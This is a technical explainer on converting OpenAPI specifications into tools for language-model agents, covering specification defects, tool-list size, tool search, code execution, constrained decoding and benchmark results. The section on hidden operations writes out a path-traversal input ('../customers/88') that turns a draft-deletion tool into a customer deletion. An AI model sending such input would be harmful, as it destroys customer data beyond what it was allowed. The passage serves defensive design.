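Notion, a note-taking service, requires callers to name a version of its API in a header, but its specification doesn't mention the header. Notion's server therefore rejects requests built from the file, even though they are well formed. Only one of Notion's 19 sampled tools worked. The wrong type in GitLab's specification caused fewer failures, 4 among 23 tools. Defects like these probably survive because programmers read the documentation and fill the gaps themselves, often without noticing that the file was incomplete.

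The test was deliberately easy for the model, because testers named the tool to use and supplied valid inputs. In one prompt from the 2025 version, the tester asked Claude to make a board called "Design Tasks" with `create_board` and then check for it with `list_boards`. For the shop, the equivalent would be an instruction to call `createRefund` on order 1042 with an amount of 4000. If a customer writes "half my order turned up smashed, can I get £40 back?", the model has to choose the tool, convert pounds to pence and pick `damaged` from the list. The 76% therefore measures whether the generated tools run, and is not evidence that a model would choose the right tool or fill in its inputs correctly without that help.

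### Repairing the specification automatically

Mastouri and colleagues also built a repair program, SpecFix, which runs before the conversion and compares the specification with the company's published documentation. It first opens the documentation in an automated browser and expands the folded sections, since a plain download would miss text that the page loads later. It then applies six fixed rules to find mismatches. One rule flags an issue if the documentation mentions authentication but the specification declares none. For each issue, the program gives OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the relevant passages from both texts. The model checks whether the mismatch is real and, if so, writes the smallest change that would remove it. Ordinary code then merges that change into the specification.

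SpecFix handles logins, server addresses and missing headers. The other two causes show up reliably only when a program calls the API, so the researchers left them out. Sixteen APIs had a total of 20 defects of the first three kinds. SpecFix found 19 and raised one false alarm, and 16 of its 19 patches for the real defects were correct. After the repairs, the success rate across all 77 APIs rose from 76% to 94.2%, and the number of APIs in which every sampled tool worked rose from 59 to 67. More than half of the gain in working tools came from Stripe and GitHub.

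In two of the three wrong patches, GPT-4.1 filled in `https://api.example.com` as the server address when the documentation gave no usable one. It should have left the defect alone. The results for individual APIs suggest that these patches were for Milvus and VictoriaMetrics, databases that customers often run on their own machines, so there may have been no single correct address to find. A stronger model might have declined to guess. The third wrong patch replaced a custom identity header with an ordinary token.

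The invented address was harmless here because `example.com` is reserved for documentation. A more plausible guess could belong to a stranger, and the handler would then send that stranger the customer's access token along with the request. A converter should therefore accept a new server address only from the API's owner or the person setting up the tools.

SpecFix's repairs also broke ten previously working calls across three APIs. In each case, it had wrongly inferred from the documentation that an operation always needed a login, when it needed one only in certain circumstances or not at all. A developer could catch such mistakes by running the same calls before and after each patch and keeping only patches that break none of them. Testing an operation like `createRefund` this way requires a test account, because every successful call moves money.

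Manual repair worked better in the 2025 version of the study, which covered 50 APIs. The researchers changed 174 lines across nine specifications, 102 of them in a single file, and the number of tools that succeeded rose from 783 to 1,022 out of 1,023. Because this version covered fewer APIs, the two results aren't directly comparable, but it suggests that the defects are usually easy to fix for someone who knows the server's requirements.

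*Agent4Spec* (2026) reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected every syntax error in two sets of specifications, but correcting the files was harder than finding the errors. The researchers had planted the errors, for example by deleting a required field, because there was no public collection of real faulty specifications with their corrections. Planted errors of this sort are visible in the file, unlike a missing header or a well-formed address that points to the wrong server.

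### Making working tools usable by a model

FastMCP's developers recommend automatic conversion for getting started and for prototypes. They warn that models do significantly better with tools that a person has designed and selected, though they give no figures. IBM's explanation is that companies wrote their specifications for programmers, who can look at neighbouring operations and read the manual, while an agent has only the operation's definition.

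*A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a better definition helps. The researchers took 88 operations from three business services for support tickets, company data and sales. A language model generated valid inputs for each operation, and a second step turned each set of inputs into a request in ordinary language. An agent then received the request with the right tool and several similar ones, and the researchers compared its call with the original inputs. Unlike the testers in Mastouri's study, they let the agent choose both the tool and the inputs.

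Adding a single sample input to the tool's description had the largest effect. With the sample, Mistral-Large handled 76% of 134 requests to the ticketing service FreshService without any error, up from 11%. The share of requests with inputs of the wrong type fell from half to a tenth. For instance, the model had put a customer's email address inside an invented `requester` field, but after seeing the sample it used the `email` field that the API expects.

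That gain is probably larger than most developers would see. The samples came from the same process as the test inputs, so they may have resembled the right answers more closely than examples in ordinary documentation would. The scoring was also strict, and changing "john doe" to "John Doe" counted as an error. When requests accurately included the inputs, the agent handled 92% of the mechanically worded ones without error, but only 65% of those most like natural speech. Across all three services, Mistral-Large completed 53% of the requests without error and Llama 3.1 405B completed 35%. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date.

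Writing samples and descriptions for hundreds of operations takes time. *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to do this work. The system infers what an operation does from its name, address, method and inputs, then writes example values and descriptions of the operation and each input. The researchers tested it on 42 operations of Salesloft, a sales service, and 86 of Kubernetes, software for running programs on many machines. With Salesloft's original text, all three models tested already chose the right tool at least 96% of the time. Kubernetes was harder because many of its operations have similar names.

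| Model, on Kubernetes | Right tool, original text | Right tool, full enrichment | Incorrect inputs, original text | Incorrect inputs, full enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 71.8% | 65.3% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3% | 91.2% | 19.1% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.3% | 92.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |

Only the middle model clearly gained. The smallest model chose tools less accurately when every tool came with more text, and its accuracy fell as low as 59.2% when the system added only tool descriptions. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the extra text confused it. The largest model's errors were often ones that documentation didn't fix, such as writing a number or a whole request body as a string. The new text was more useful for a search program that selects likely tools before the model sees them. The right Kubernetes tool was among the program's top three for 71% of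 requests with the original descriptions and for about 80% with full enrichment.

In another test, with 46 IT support tools and 600 requests, the generated text improved the rate of correct calls by 27% and did about as well as text that developers had written and tested. The tools used for comparison had no input descriptions, and their own descriptions only repeated their names, so the improvement would be smaller for an API with decent documentation. IBM researchers wrote both this paper and the one by Bandlamudi and colleagues, and IBM sells the product that uses the system.

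Better wording is also limited because software can't enforce a rule written only in a description. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) audited 2,501 public OpenAPI files and found that only 15.2% of inputs had any rule that software can check, such as a list of permitted values, a format or a maximum. Many inputs, such as a customer's name, need no such rule. But 40.1% of the files stated at least one rule in a description and left it out of the schema.

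Li and colleagues then sent deliberately faulty calls to live services from 27 companies. All 111 calls that broke a rule in the schema returned an error message. Of the 61 calls that broke a rule stated only in the description, 44 failed silently, meaning the service reported success and returned nothing, or returned results that ignored part of the request. Nearly all of the error messages came from Monid, an intermediary that checked each call against the schema before passing it on. The result supports checking calls against a schema, but it doesn't show that the companies' own servers enforce schema rules more reliably than rules in the description. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, which has an interest in showing that such checks work.

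One of these services, a search for people by department, accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only "e.g. 'executive'". Twelve models made 88 attempts at requests for other departments, and all used a name the service didn't recognise. When they wrote `engineering`, for instance, the service returned an empty list with a success status, as if the department were empty. When the researchers listed the accepted names in the schema as the permitted values, none of 89 attempts failed in this way. The sample inputs in the FreshService experiment helped because they showed the model which fields to fill and in what form, but a single example can't show which other values a service accepts.

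The example shop's `reason` field already has such a list. If the shop had described the field as "text, e.g. 'damaged'" instead, a model might have written `broken`, and a lenient server could have created the refund and dropped the reason. Adding a list takes one line, but a converter can't add it if the specification doesn't contain the values. Li and colleagues had to find the department names by trial and error, though the company that runs the service could have copied them from its own code.

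## Which operations to expose, and how to group them

The example shop's specification has three operations, so a converter that turns each one into a tool produces a list that any model can handle. Stripe's specification has 583 operations and GitHub's has 1,114. Offering every operation as a tool at that scale fills the model's context with definitions and makes the model choose among many similar tools.

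### The space that definitions take up

Models read text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. (They have nothing to do with access tokens.) If one definition takes 300 tokens, Stripe's whole API takes:

```text
583 operations × 300 tokens = 174,900 tokens
```

The definitions of 583 tools take up about 175,000 tokens, which leaves about 25,000 in a 200,000-token context window for the instructions, the conversation and the results of calls. A larger window has room, but the model has to process the definitions each time it runs. The £40 refund takes three runs, two for the calls and one for the closing message. Those runs include about 525,000 tokens of definitions with all 583 tools, compared with 1,800 with only the two tools the task needs.

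The figure of 300 is an assumption, and real definitions vary a lot in size. Cloudflare, which sells security and hosting services for websites, says that 2,594 tools for its own API would take up about 1.17 million tokens, or 450 each. Listing only the required inputs cuts that to 94 each. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives an example with 58 tools from five services that take up about 55,000 tokens, or 950 each. At these sizes, the tools for Stripe's API would take up between 55,000 and 550,000 tokens.

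*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a deployment at PayPal whose tool definitions took up 140,200 tokens, 70% of the model's context window. Model providers can cache text that repeats between runs, which lowers the cost, but cached definitions still take up space in the window. Long tool lists can also slow the model down. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to produce a call with 120 tools for a cloud service and more than 200 seconds with 180.

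### How accuracy changes with the number of tools

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) tested how irrelevant tools affect accuracy by adding them to 858 requests from an existing test. The lists ranged from about 49 tools to about 741, and the right tool's position in them varied. On the simplest requests, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 94% in the best condition to 76% in the worst, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93% to 22%. Badly formatted calls were among the most common errors, so choosing the wrong tool was only part of the problem.

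Other papers often quote this study's finding of a 7% to 85% loss. That range compares each model's best condition with its worst, so it overstates the average loss, and the highest losses come from small models that are now old. But the added tools were random, and a real API's operations resemble each other much more, so the study may understate the loss for a real API.

Newer models lose less accuracy when given a long list of tools, though most still lose some. *TRACER* (2026) compared a full list of 128 tools with a selection of five. Three of four models chose more accurately from the short list, GPT-5.4 by 4.7 points, while Grok-4 did about equally well with both. But on a banking test, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list, because a selection can leave out the tool the model needs.

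*EarthVerse* (2026), a set of tasks in Earth science, shows a larger loss. An agent with 170 tools scored 9.8 points lower than the same agent with six general ones, such as file search and Python, and used 19% more tokens. The score didn't fall steadily as the list grew, so length alone can't explain the loss. The extra tools offered similar analyses with different assumptions about units or methods, and the agent mixed their results. A shop's API could cause the same problem by offering `createRefund`, `issueCredit` and `cancelOrder`, all of which give money back.

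Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* covers the company's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, and still gives 30 to 50 tools as the point where Claude's choices get worse. The page gives no measurements for that model. It seems reasonable to expect recent models to lose a few points of accuracy with about a hundred tools, and more if the tools overlap.

### What developers leave out

Developers of official MCP servers mostly avoid long tool lists by leaving operations out. Mastouri and colleagues matched the tools of 42 servers with the operations in the same companies' OpenAPI files. The median server exposed 19% of the operations.

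| Size of API | Servers | Median share of operations exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 operations | 10 | 68% |
| Medium | 11 | 14% |
| Large | 13 | 19% |
| More than 300 operations | 8 | 6% |

Only five servers exposed every operation. On average, servers exposed 38% of an API's reading operations, 28% of those that create or change something and 20% of those that delete. Analytics had the highest share of any subject area at 41%, while logins and permissions had about 5%. A developer following this pattern would keep the shop's `getOrder` and drop `deleteCustomer`. The choice is harder for `createRefund`, since it changes something but is also the reason the customer is talking to the assistant.

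The percentages are approximate because GPT-4.1 did most of the matching. In a sample that people had matched by hand, it found exactly the same operations as they did for 78% of the tools. The study examined the developers' code and not their reasons, so it can't show whether they were being cautious about risky operations or guessing what users want.

### Five ways to merge operations

Of the 968 tools in the comparison, 89.8% corresponded to a single operation. The other 99 combined several, and most of them followed one of five patterns:

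| Pattern | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List and single item | 33 | Shortcut's tool returns all workflows, or one if the model gives its identifier |
| Several views of one thing | 20 | Grafana's tool lists, searches and looks up an organisation's users |
| Changes of state | 16 | GitGuardian's `manage_incident` assigns, resolves, ignores or reopens a security incident |
| Wide and narrow scope | 12 | Mailgun's tool returns email statistics for the whole account or for one domain |
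| Read, change and delete | 6 | GitHub's tool reads, sets or removes a user's notifications for a repository |

Merging read-only operations into one tool is fairly safe. Merging a read with a deletion makes approval harder, because a host program that asks the user to approve each tool by name can't allow one without the other unless it also checks the input that selects the action. Giving the merged tool the `ReadOnlyHint` annotation would also be inaccurate, even though many of its calls change nothing.

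Mastouri and colleagues turned these habits into rules for their converter, AutoMCP. It first labels each operation and removes those whose labels all belong to six groups that developers usually omit: authentication, authorization, settings, user management, deprecated operations and deletions. An operation with even one other label stays, so the filter can let a deletion through. The converter then looks for pairs like these:

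```diff
- GET /orders              → listOrders()
- GET /orders/{orderId}    → getOrder(orderId)
+ both                     → getOrders(orderId, optional)
```

Across 77 APIs, filtering cut the median number of tools from 73 to 60, and merging cut it to 49. The researchers tested the merged tools for 232 operations, and all of them worked both with and without an identifier. They didn't test whether models chose tools better from the shorter lists. For the largest APIs, the rules remove far too few tools. GitHub's list shrank by 325 tools to 789, while GitHub's own developers offer 51.

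### Searching for tools on demand

A host program can instead keep every tool available but show the model only a few at a time. In Anthropic's version, the developer marks most tools with `defer_loading`:

```json
{"tools": [
  {"type": "tool_search_tool_bm25_20251119",
   "name": "tool_search_tool_bm25"},
  {"name": "getOrder", "description": "Read one order",
   "input_schema": {"...": "..."}},
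  {"name": "createRefund",
   "description": "Refund all or part of an order. Amount in pence.",
   "input_schema": {"...": "..."},
   "defer_loading": true}]}
```

The model's context starts with the search tool and `getOrder`. When the customer asks for a refund, Claude writes a search such as "refund order". Anthropic's servers compare it with the names and descriptions of the tools and their inputs, and return up to five matches by default. Claude then gets the full definition of `createRefund` in its context and can call that tool. One request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools.

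In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, tool search cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic sells the feature and didn't publish the test tasks, but the smaller gain for the newer model fits the other evidence that long tool lists now do less harm. Anthropic has since made tool search the default in its kit for building agents, and GitHub offers it in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant.

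Searching for tools adds a step and a new way to fail. If a search finds nothing, Claude gets an empty list and no error, and may wrongly tell the customer that the shop doesn't offer refunds. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) used a search that compares meanings instead of words. With 121 tools, the right one was among the top three results 97.1% of the time, and the definitions took 99.6% fewer tokens. Search is harder in larger libraries. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a plain search scored 0.50 with 4,000 tools and 0.42 with 8,000, on a scale where 1 means that it returned all the right tools and no wrong ones.

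A separate model can also choose the tools before the main model starts. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested this on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, using three open models that run on a single machine. Selecting tools first cut token use by 38% to 52%, but only the weakest model, Nemotron-3-Nano, clearly completed more tasks (56%, up from 36%). For the two stronger models, the main benefit with this many tools was lower token use.

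None of this is worthwhile for an API the size of the example shop's. Anthropic recommends an ordinary tool list for fewer than ten tools. For longer lists, it advises developers to keep the three to five most used tools always loaded.

### Tools and published workflows for a whole task

Another way to shorten the list is to build each tool around something a customer wants done. The shop's developer could replace `getOrder` and `createRefund` with one function:

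```python
def request_refund(order_id, amount, reason):
    order = shop.get_order(order_id)
    if amount > order["refundable"]:
        return {"refunded": False,
                "refundable": order["refundable"]}
    refund = shop.create_refund(order_id, amount, reason)
    return {"refunded": True, "refund_id": refund["id"]}
```

The model now makes one call instead of two, and it can't skip the check on the amount. If only £35 remains refundable, the function returns that figure and the model can tell the customer. But the function checks only what its developer thought of. If the order record shows that the shop has already sent a replacement, a model that reads the record might stop and ask, but this function would go ahead with the refund. It also can't tell a customer when the parcel will arrive, so the developer has to write another tool for that.

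Mastouri and colleagues found tools that coordinate several calls in only 4 of the 87 servers that rely entirely on a company's REST API. A typical tool of this kind starts a long job, checks on it until it finishes and returns the result. No one seems to have directly measured how much such tools improve accuracy, so the main argument for them is that they shorten the list of tools and leave the model fewer decisions.

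A service can also publish the steps of a task as a file. The OpenAPI Initiative released a format for this, Arazzo, in 2024. An Arazzo file refers to operations in an OpenAPI file and states their order, the data that passes between them and the conditions for continuing. The shop's refund might look like this:

```yaml
arazzo: 1.0.1
info: { title: Shop workflows, version: "1.0" }
sourceDescriptions:
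  - name: shop
    url: https://api.shop.example/openapi.yaml
    type: openapi
workflows:
  - workflowId: refundOrder
    inputs:
      type: object
      properties:
        orderId: { type: integer }
        amount: { type: integer }
      required: [orderId, amount]
    steps:
      - stepId: readOrder
        operationId: getOrder
        parameters:
          - { name: orderId, in: path, value: $inputs.orderId }
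        successCriteria:
          - condition: $statusCode == 200
          - condition: $response.body#/refundable >= $inputs.amount
      - stepId: refund
        operationId: createRefund
        parameters:
          - { name: orderId, in: path, value: $inputs.orderId }
        requestBody:
          contentType: application/json
          payload: { amount: $inputs.amount }
        successCriteria:
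          - condition: $statusCode == 201
```

The second condition under `readOrder` compares the requested amount with the order, which the JSON Schema for `createRefund` can't do. If the condition fails, the workflow stops before the refund.

A host program could run these steps itself and offer the model a single tool called `refundOrder`. It could also put the file in the context as instructions, but the model could then depart from them. Unlike the Python function, the file has to be written only once for all assistants. But it can fall out of date, like a tool definition, and it helps only if host programs read it, which MCP doesn't require. There seem to be no published measurements of how Arazzo or task-level tools affect accuracy or token use.

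### Letting the model write code

Instead of having developers prepare every combination of calls, a host program can let the model write a short program that makes them. Carey, in *Code Mode*, describes how Cloudflare did this for its whole API with two tools. `search` runs the model's JavaScript on the OpenAPI file, and `execute` runs JavaScript that can send requests. For the shop, the model might write these two pieces of code:

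```js
// for search: which operations concern refunds?
async () => Object.entries(spec.paths)
  .filter(([path]) => path.includes("refunds"))

// for execute: check the order, then request the refund
async () => {
  const order = await shop.request(
    { method: "GET", path: "/orders/1042" });
  if (order.refundable < 4000)
    return { refundable: order.refundable };
  return shop.request({
    method: "POST", path: "/orders/1042/refunds",
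    body: { amount: 4000, reason: "damaged" } });
}
```

The two definitions take about 1,000 tokens however large the API is. Cloudflare advertises this as a 99.9% saving over the full 1.17 million tokens, but that figure leaves out the search results and the code, which also take up context. In Carey's example, an agent that looked into protecting a website from an attack needed four tool calls, and each returned more text for the model to read.

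Anthropic's version, programmatic tool calling, keeps the ordinary tools and lets Python code call them. It helps most when a task involves a lot of data. To find employees who overspent on travel, a script can fetch more than 2,000 expense items, add them up and return two or three names. Without the script, all the items would enter the context, where models can overlook them. Kate and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about tool results fell from 69% to 64% as the results grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, and the accuracy of most other models fell far more. On complex research tasks, programmatic calling cut Anthropic's average token use by 37%. For a single call with a short result, such as reading order 1042, it only adds overhead.

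Rai's experiment also compared code with ordinary MCP calls:

| Model | Tasks completed, ordinary calls | Tasks completed, code | Tasks completed, code without result descriptions | Tokens per task, ordinary calls | Tokens per task, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86% | 99% | 98% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87% | 89% | 66% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36% | 56% | 16% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

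All three models used fewer tokens with code, and two of them clearly completed more tasks. Gemma's small gain could be due to chance, since the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. Having a separate model choose the tools first did not clearly improve results further, even after Rai doubled the number of tasks.

When Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse writing code than making ordinary calls. A model that makes ordinary calls sees each result before it writes the next call, but code has to name the fields in advance. The example shop's file describes the result of `getOrder` only as "The order", so a model would have to guess the field names. If it guesses `refundable` and the real name is `refundable_amount`, then `order.refundable` is undefined, JavaScript evaluates the comparison as false, and the code requests the refund without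 having checked anything. The shop can prevent this by adding a schema for the response.

Code also suits some models better than others. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), 11 of 14 models did at least as well with code as with ordinary calls, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. The other three, all older OpenAI models, lost between 20 and 27 points. Across all the models, code scored an average of 14 points lower on requests that needed several independent calls at once.

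The host program needs a sandbox, a closed environment for running unreviewed code. Cloudflare's sandbox has no file system and blocks outside connections by default. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the code receives a function for sending requests but never the credential. According to Rai's summary, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) found that code execution saves tokens and time but also enlarges the attack surface.

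Individual calls also become harder to check. In Cloudflare's design, the host program receives a call to `execute` with a block of JavaScript, whether the code reads an order or deletes a customer. The schema for `createRefund` no longer applies to the model's output, so the function that sends requests has to enforce it. In Anthropic's design, the host program still receives each call from the code as a call to a named tool with separate inputs, and the developer chooses which tools code may call. A shop's developer could let code call `getOrder` but require an ordinary tool call, with the customer's confirmation, for `createRefund`.

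### Hidden operations and the credential behind them

Leaving `deleteCustomer` off the list prevents the model from calling it in the ordinary way. But the shop's server doesn't receive that list, so if the access token includes `customers:delete`, the server will accept any valid deletion request sent with it.

Such a request can come from a fault in another tool. Suppose the shop also offers `deleteDraft`, which removes an unfinished order, and its handler inserts the draft's identifier into the address without checking it:

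```text
draftId:  ../customers/88
address:  DELETE /v1/drafts/../customers/88
becomes:  DELETE /v1/customers/88
```

Many HTTP programs resolve the two dots in a path by going up a level, as a file system does, so a tool for deleting drafts deletes customer 88 instead. Code that the model writes can delete the customer directly if its request function accepts any path. Tool search doesn't restrict access either, because the model can still find and use a deferred tool by searching for it.

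Mastouri and colleagues found that only 23 (26.4%) of the 87 servers that rely entirely on a REST API let the operator choose which tools to enable. The other 64 offer every tool from the start, so an operator who wants to rule out deletions has to edit the server's code, filter the tools in the host program or use a more limited credential.

Only the limited credential also restricts faulty handlers and code that the model writes. Users of Cloudflare's server, for example, select permissions when they connect, and the server limits the access token to those. If the shop's token lacks `customers:delete`, the shop's server rejects any request to delete a customer, no matter which program sends it.

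## How the model fills in a call, and what validation can catch

Once the model has chosen `createRefund`, it has to fill in an order number, an amount in pence and a reason. The call can go wrong in three ways:

| Error | Refund example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call: breaks the schema | `"amount": "£40"` | The host program's schema check stops it |
| Impossible call: fits the schema, but the shop can't carry it out | `"orderId": 9999`, and no such order exists | The shop returns an error |
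| Wrong call: valid and possible, but not what the customer asked for | `"amount": 40`, which means 40p | The refund goes through |

This division follows *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), which calls the three categories interface misuse, execution failures and semantic misuse.

The same mistake can have different results. Suppose the model swaps two digits and writes order 1024. If order 1024 doesn't exist, the shop returns an error. If it belongs to someone else, the shop's ownership check blocks the refund. But if the customer also placed order 1024, the shop refunds the wrong order and reports success.

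Wrong values seem to be much more common than wrong types. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes a system that generates test scenarios, including tool calls, from tool definitions. Only 42% of its records had fully correct inputs. The main problem was an inaccurate value in 223 of the faulty records and a wrong type in 31. Optional inputs with unclear meanings caused particular trouble.

Code that runs after the model can also make a correct call wrong. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined agents that operate graphical programs and attributed 82 of 335 failures to tools that accepted, translated or ran an action without adequate checks. In some cases, the code that fills in defaults and rewrites inputs had changed the meaning of a valid call. The shop's handler could do this if its developer expected amounts in pounds and multiplied them all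 by 100 to get pence. A correct call for a 50p refund would then pay out £50, which is within the £65 the customer paid.

### Constrained decoding

The host program can reject a malformed call after the model has written it. The software that runs the model can also prevent such calls while the model is writing, through constrained decoding. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that the schema forbids at that point and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

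```text
P_new(t) = P(t) / Z   if the schema allows token t here
P_new(t) = 0          if it does not
Z        = the sum of P over all allowed tokens
```

Suppose the model has written `{"orderId": 1042, "amount": ` and is considering only three tokens. (Many models would split 4000 into two tokens, but the principle is the same.)

| Next token | Probability before | Allowed? | Probability after |
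|---|---|---|---|
| `4000` | 0.50 | yes | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 |
| `40` | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |
| `"£` | 0.20 | no, `amount` is an integer | 0 |

The constraint puts an integer in the right place and raises the chance of the right amount, but it also raises the chance of a 40p refund from 30% to 37.5%. Without the constraint, a fifth of the calls would have failed the schema check, and the model could have used the error message to try again.

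Constrained decoding guarantees that a call has the required fields, the right types and only permitted values from any lists in the schema, as long as the decoder supports every keyword in the schema and the output doesn't reach its length limit before the call is complete. It doesn't guarantee that order 1042 exists or that the customer wanted £40.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that the method can't make the right answer less likely if the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. The method divides the probability of a complete answer by the Z of every step, and no Z is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the schema permits the right answer. If the customer never gave an order number, the right response is to ask for it, but a model that has to produce a call must put some integer under `orderId`. A host program should therefore let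 the model reply in ordinary text and apply the schema only once the model has started a call.

Constrained decoding also considers only the next token, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax*. Say the model is filling in `reason` and, without constraints, would write `damaged` with a probability of 40% and `not intact` with a probability of 60%. The shop's list doesn't include `not intact`, but the decoder allows `not` because `not_received` also begins with it. After that, only `_received` fits. The chance of `damaged` is still 40%, as the proof implies. In the other 60% of cases, constrained decoding turns a malformed call, which the host program would have rejected, into a valid call that records the parcel as never delivered.

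### The effect on answer quality

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format makes the content of an answer worse, and which part of the process is responsible. Lee and colleagues gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format such as JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it in the decoder accounted for only 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three open models on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly or even raised it, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B.

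Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and attribute most of the apparent loss from constrained decoding to comparisons that changed the prompt along with the decoder. When the prompt and expected format were the same, constrained decoding did at least as well as free decoding. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that also narrowed the possible answers, for instance to exactly four letters. This supports using specific schemas, though the tasks had simple answers and no tool calls.

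The disagreement matters less for newer commercial models. Three of the four that Lee and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, but it had no such problem with JSON, the format of tool calls.

Small models do better if they work out the answer before the constraint applies. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) had models write an unconstrained draft and then produce the JSON from it. On school mathematics, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15% to 39% for a one-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues also found that separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the loss, but they warn against applying their results to function calling, where the constraints define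 what is correct as well as how it is formatted. A refund call contains three short values, and the model can reason before it starts writing them, so the loss is probably small for a current commercial model, but a developer who uses a small open model should measure it.

A more radical option is to stop using JSON to choose the tool. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), the model goes through the list of tools and writes YES or NO next to each. The paper reported higher accuracy than with JSON calls across 6,400 trials with 10 models, and *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models. Arguments such as the order number and the amount still have to be in a format that ordinary software can read.

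### Valid calls that are still wrong

Sigdel and Baral tried to isolate the effect of using a schema. They wrote one set of rules for each tool and generated two versions from it, a prose description and a JSON Schema. A third version used the same schema but returned detailed error messages naming the faulty field. The model had to diagnose faults in a small software system within 3 to 12 steps.

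| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Impossible calls | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

With schemas, the model made fewer malformed calls but more wrong ones, so the average number of errors hardly changed (6.86 with prose and 6.75 with schemas). Some increase in wrong calls was to be expected, because a call has to be valid before it can count as wrong. The experiment tested only one very small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and it completed none of the eight tasks under any condition. The experiment therefore can't show whether schemas help an assistant finish its work.

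In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Yin Li (2026) ran a larger test of 2,400 calls, in which four open models had to turn restaurant orders into executable JSON. The prompt always included the schema, and in half of the calls the provider also enforced it. The test thus measures the effect of enforcement, whereas Sigdel and Baral compared ways of presenting the rules. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right order exactly. An unsafe acceptance meant accepting an order that the restaurant should have refused or queried, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy.

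| Model | Fits the schema, not enforced → enforced | Correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema made every answer valid but did little for correctness, though it did reduce unsafe acceptances for the two smallest models. Typical mistakes would fit any schema. For example, when asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, Qwen3 ordered both with avocado.

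The scoring was harsh. GPT-OSS made the right decision to accept, query or refuse 98.7% of the time, so most of its failures were in the details of the record. All four models are well behind the best current ones, and the orders came from templates, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current assistant would perform. But the gap between valid and correct output would matter even if it were much smaller. Li recommends that a program check each order against the menu and the safety rules, and refuse to act if the check fails. For the refund, the host program could look up order 1042, confirm that £40 remains refundable and show the customer the amount in pounds, since a customer would probably notice if it said £0.40.

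### What single-call benchmarks measure

The best-known test of tool calls is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, each item consists of a request, a set of functions with typed inputs and the correct calls. Written in that form, the refund might look like this:

```json
{"request": "Order 1042 came damaged. Please refund £40.",
 "functions": ["createRefund(orderId: integer, amount: integer,
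                reason: string)"],
 "correct_calls": [{"createRefund":
   {"orderId": 1042, "amount": 4000, "reason": "damaged"}}]}
```

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) notes that leading models choose well on single-turn items but do worse when a task runs over several turns. Even the single-turn results may be too favourable. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) cautions that the parts of the leaderboard it used have clean, well-defined schemas, which production tools often lack. The item above, by contrast, is unfairly hard because nothing in it mentions pence.

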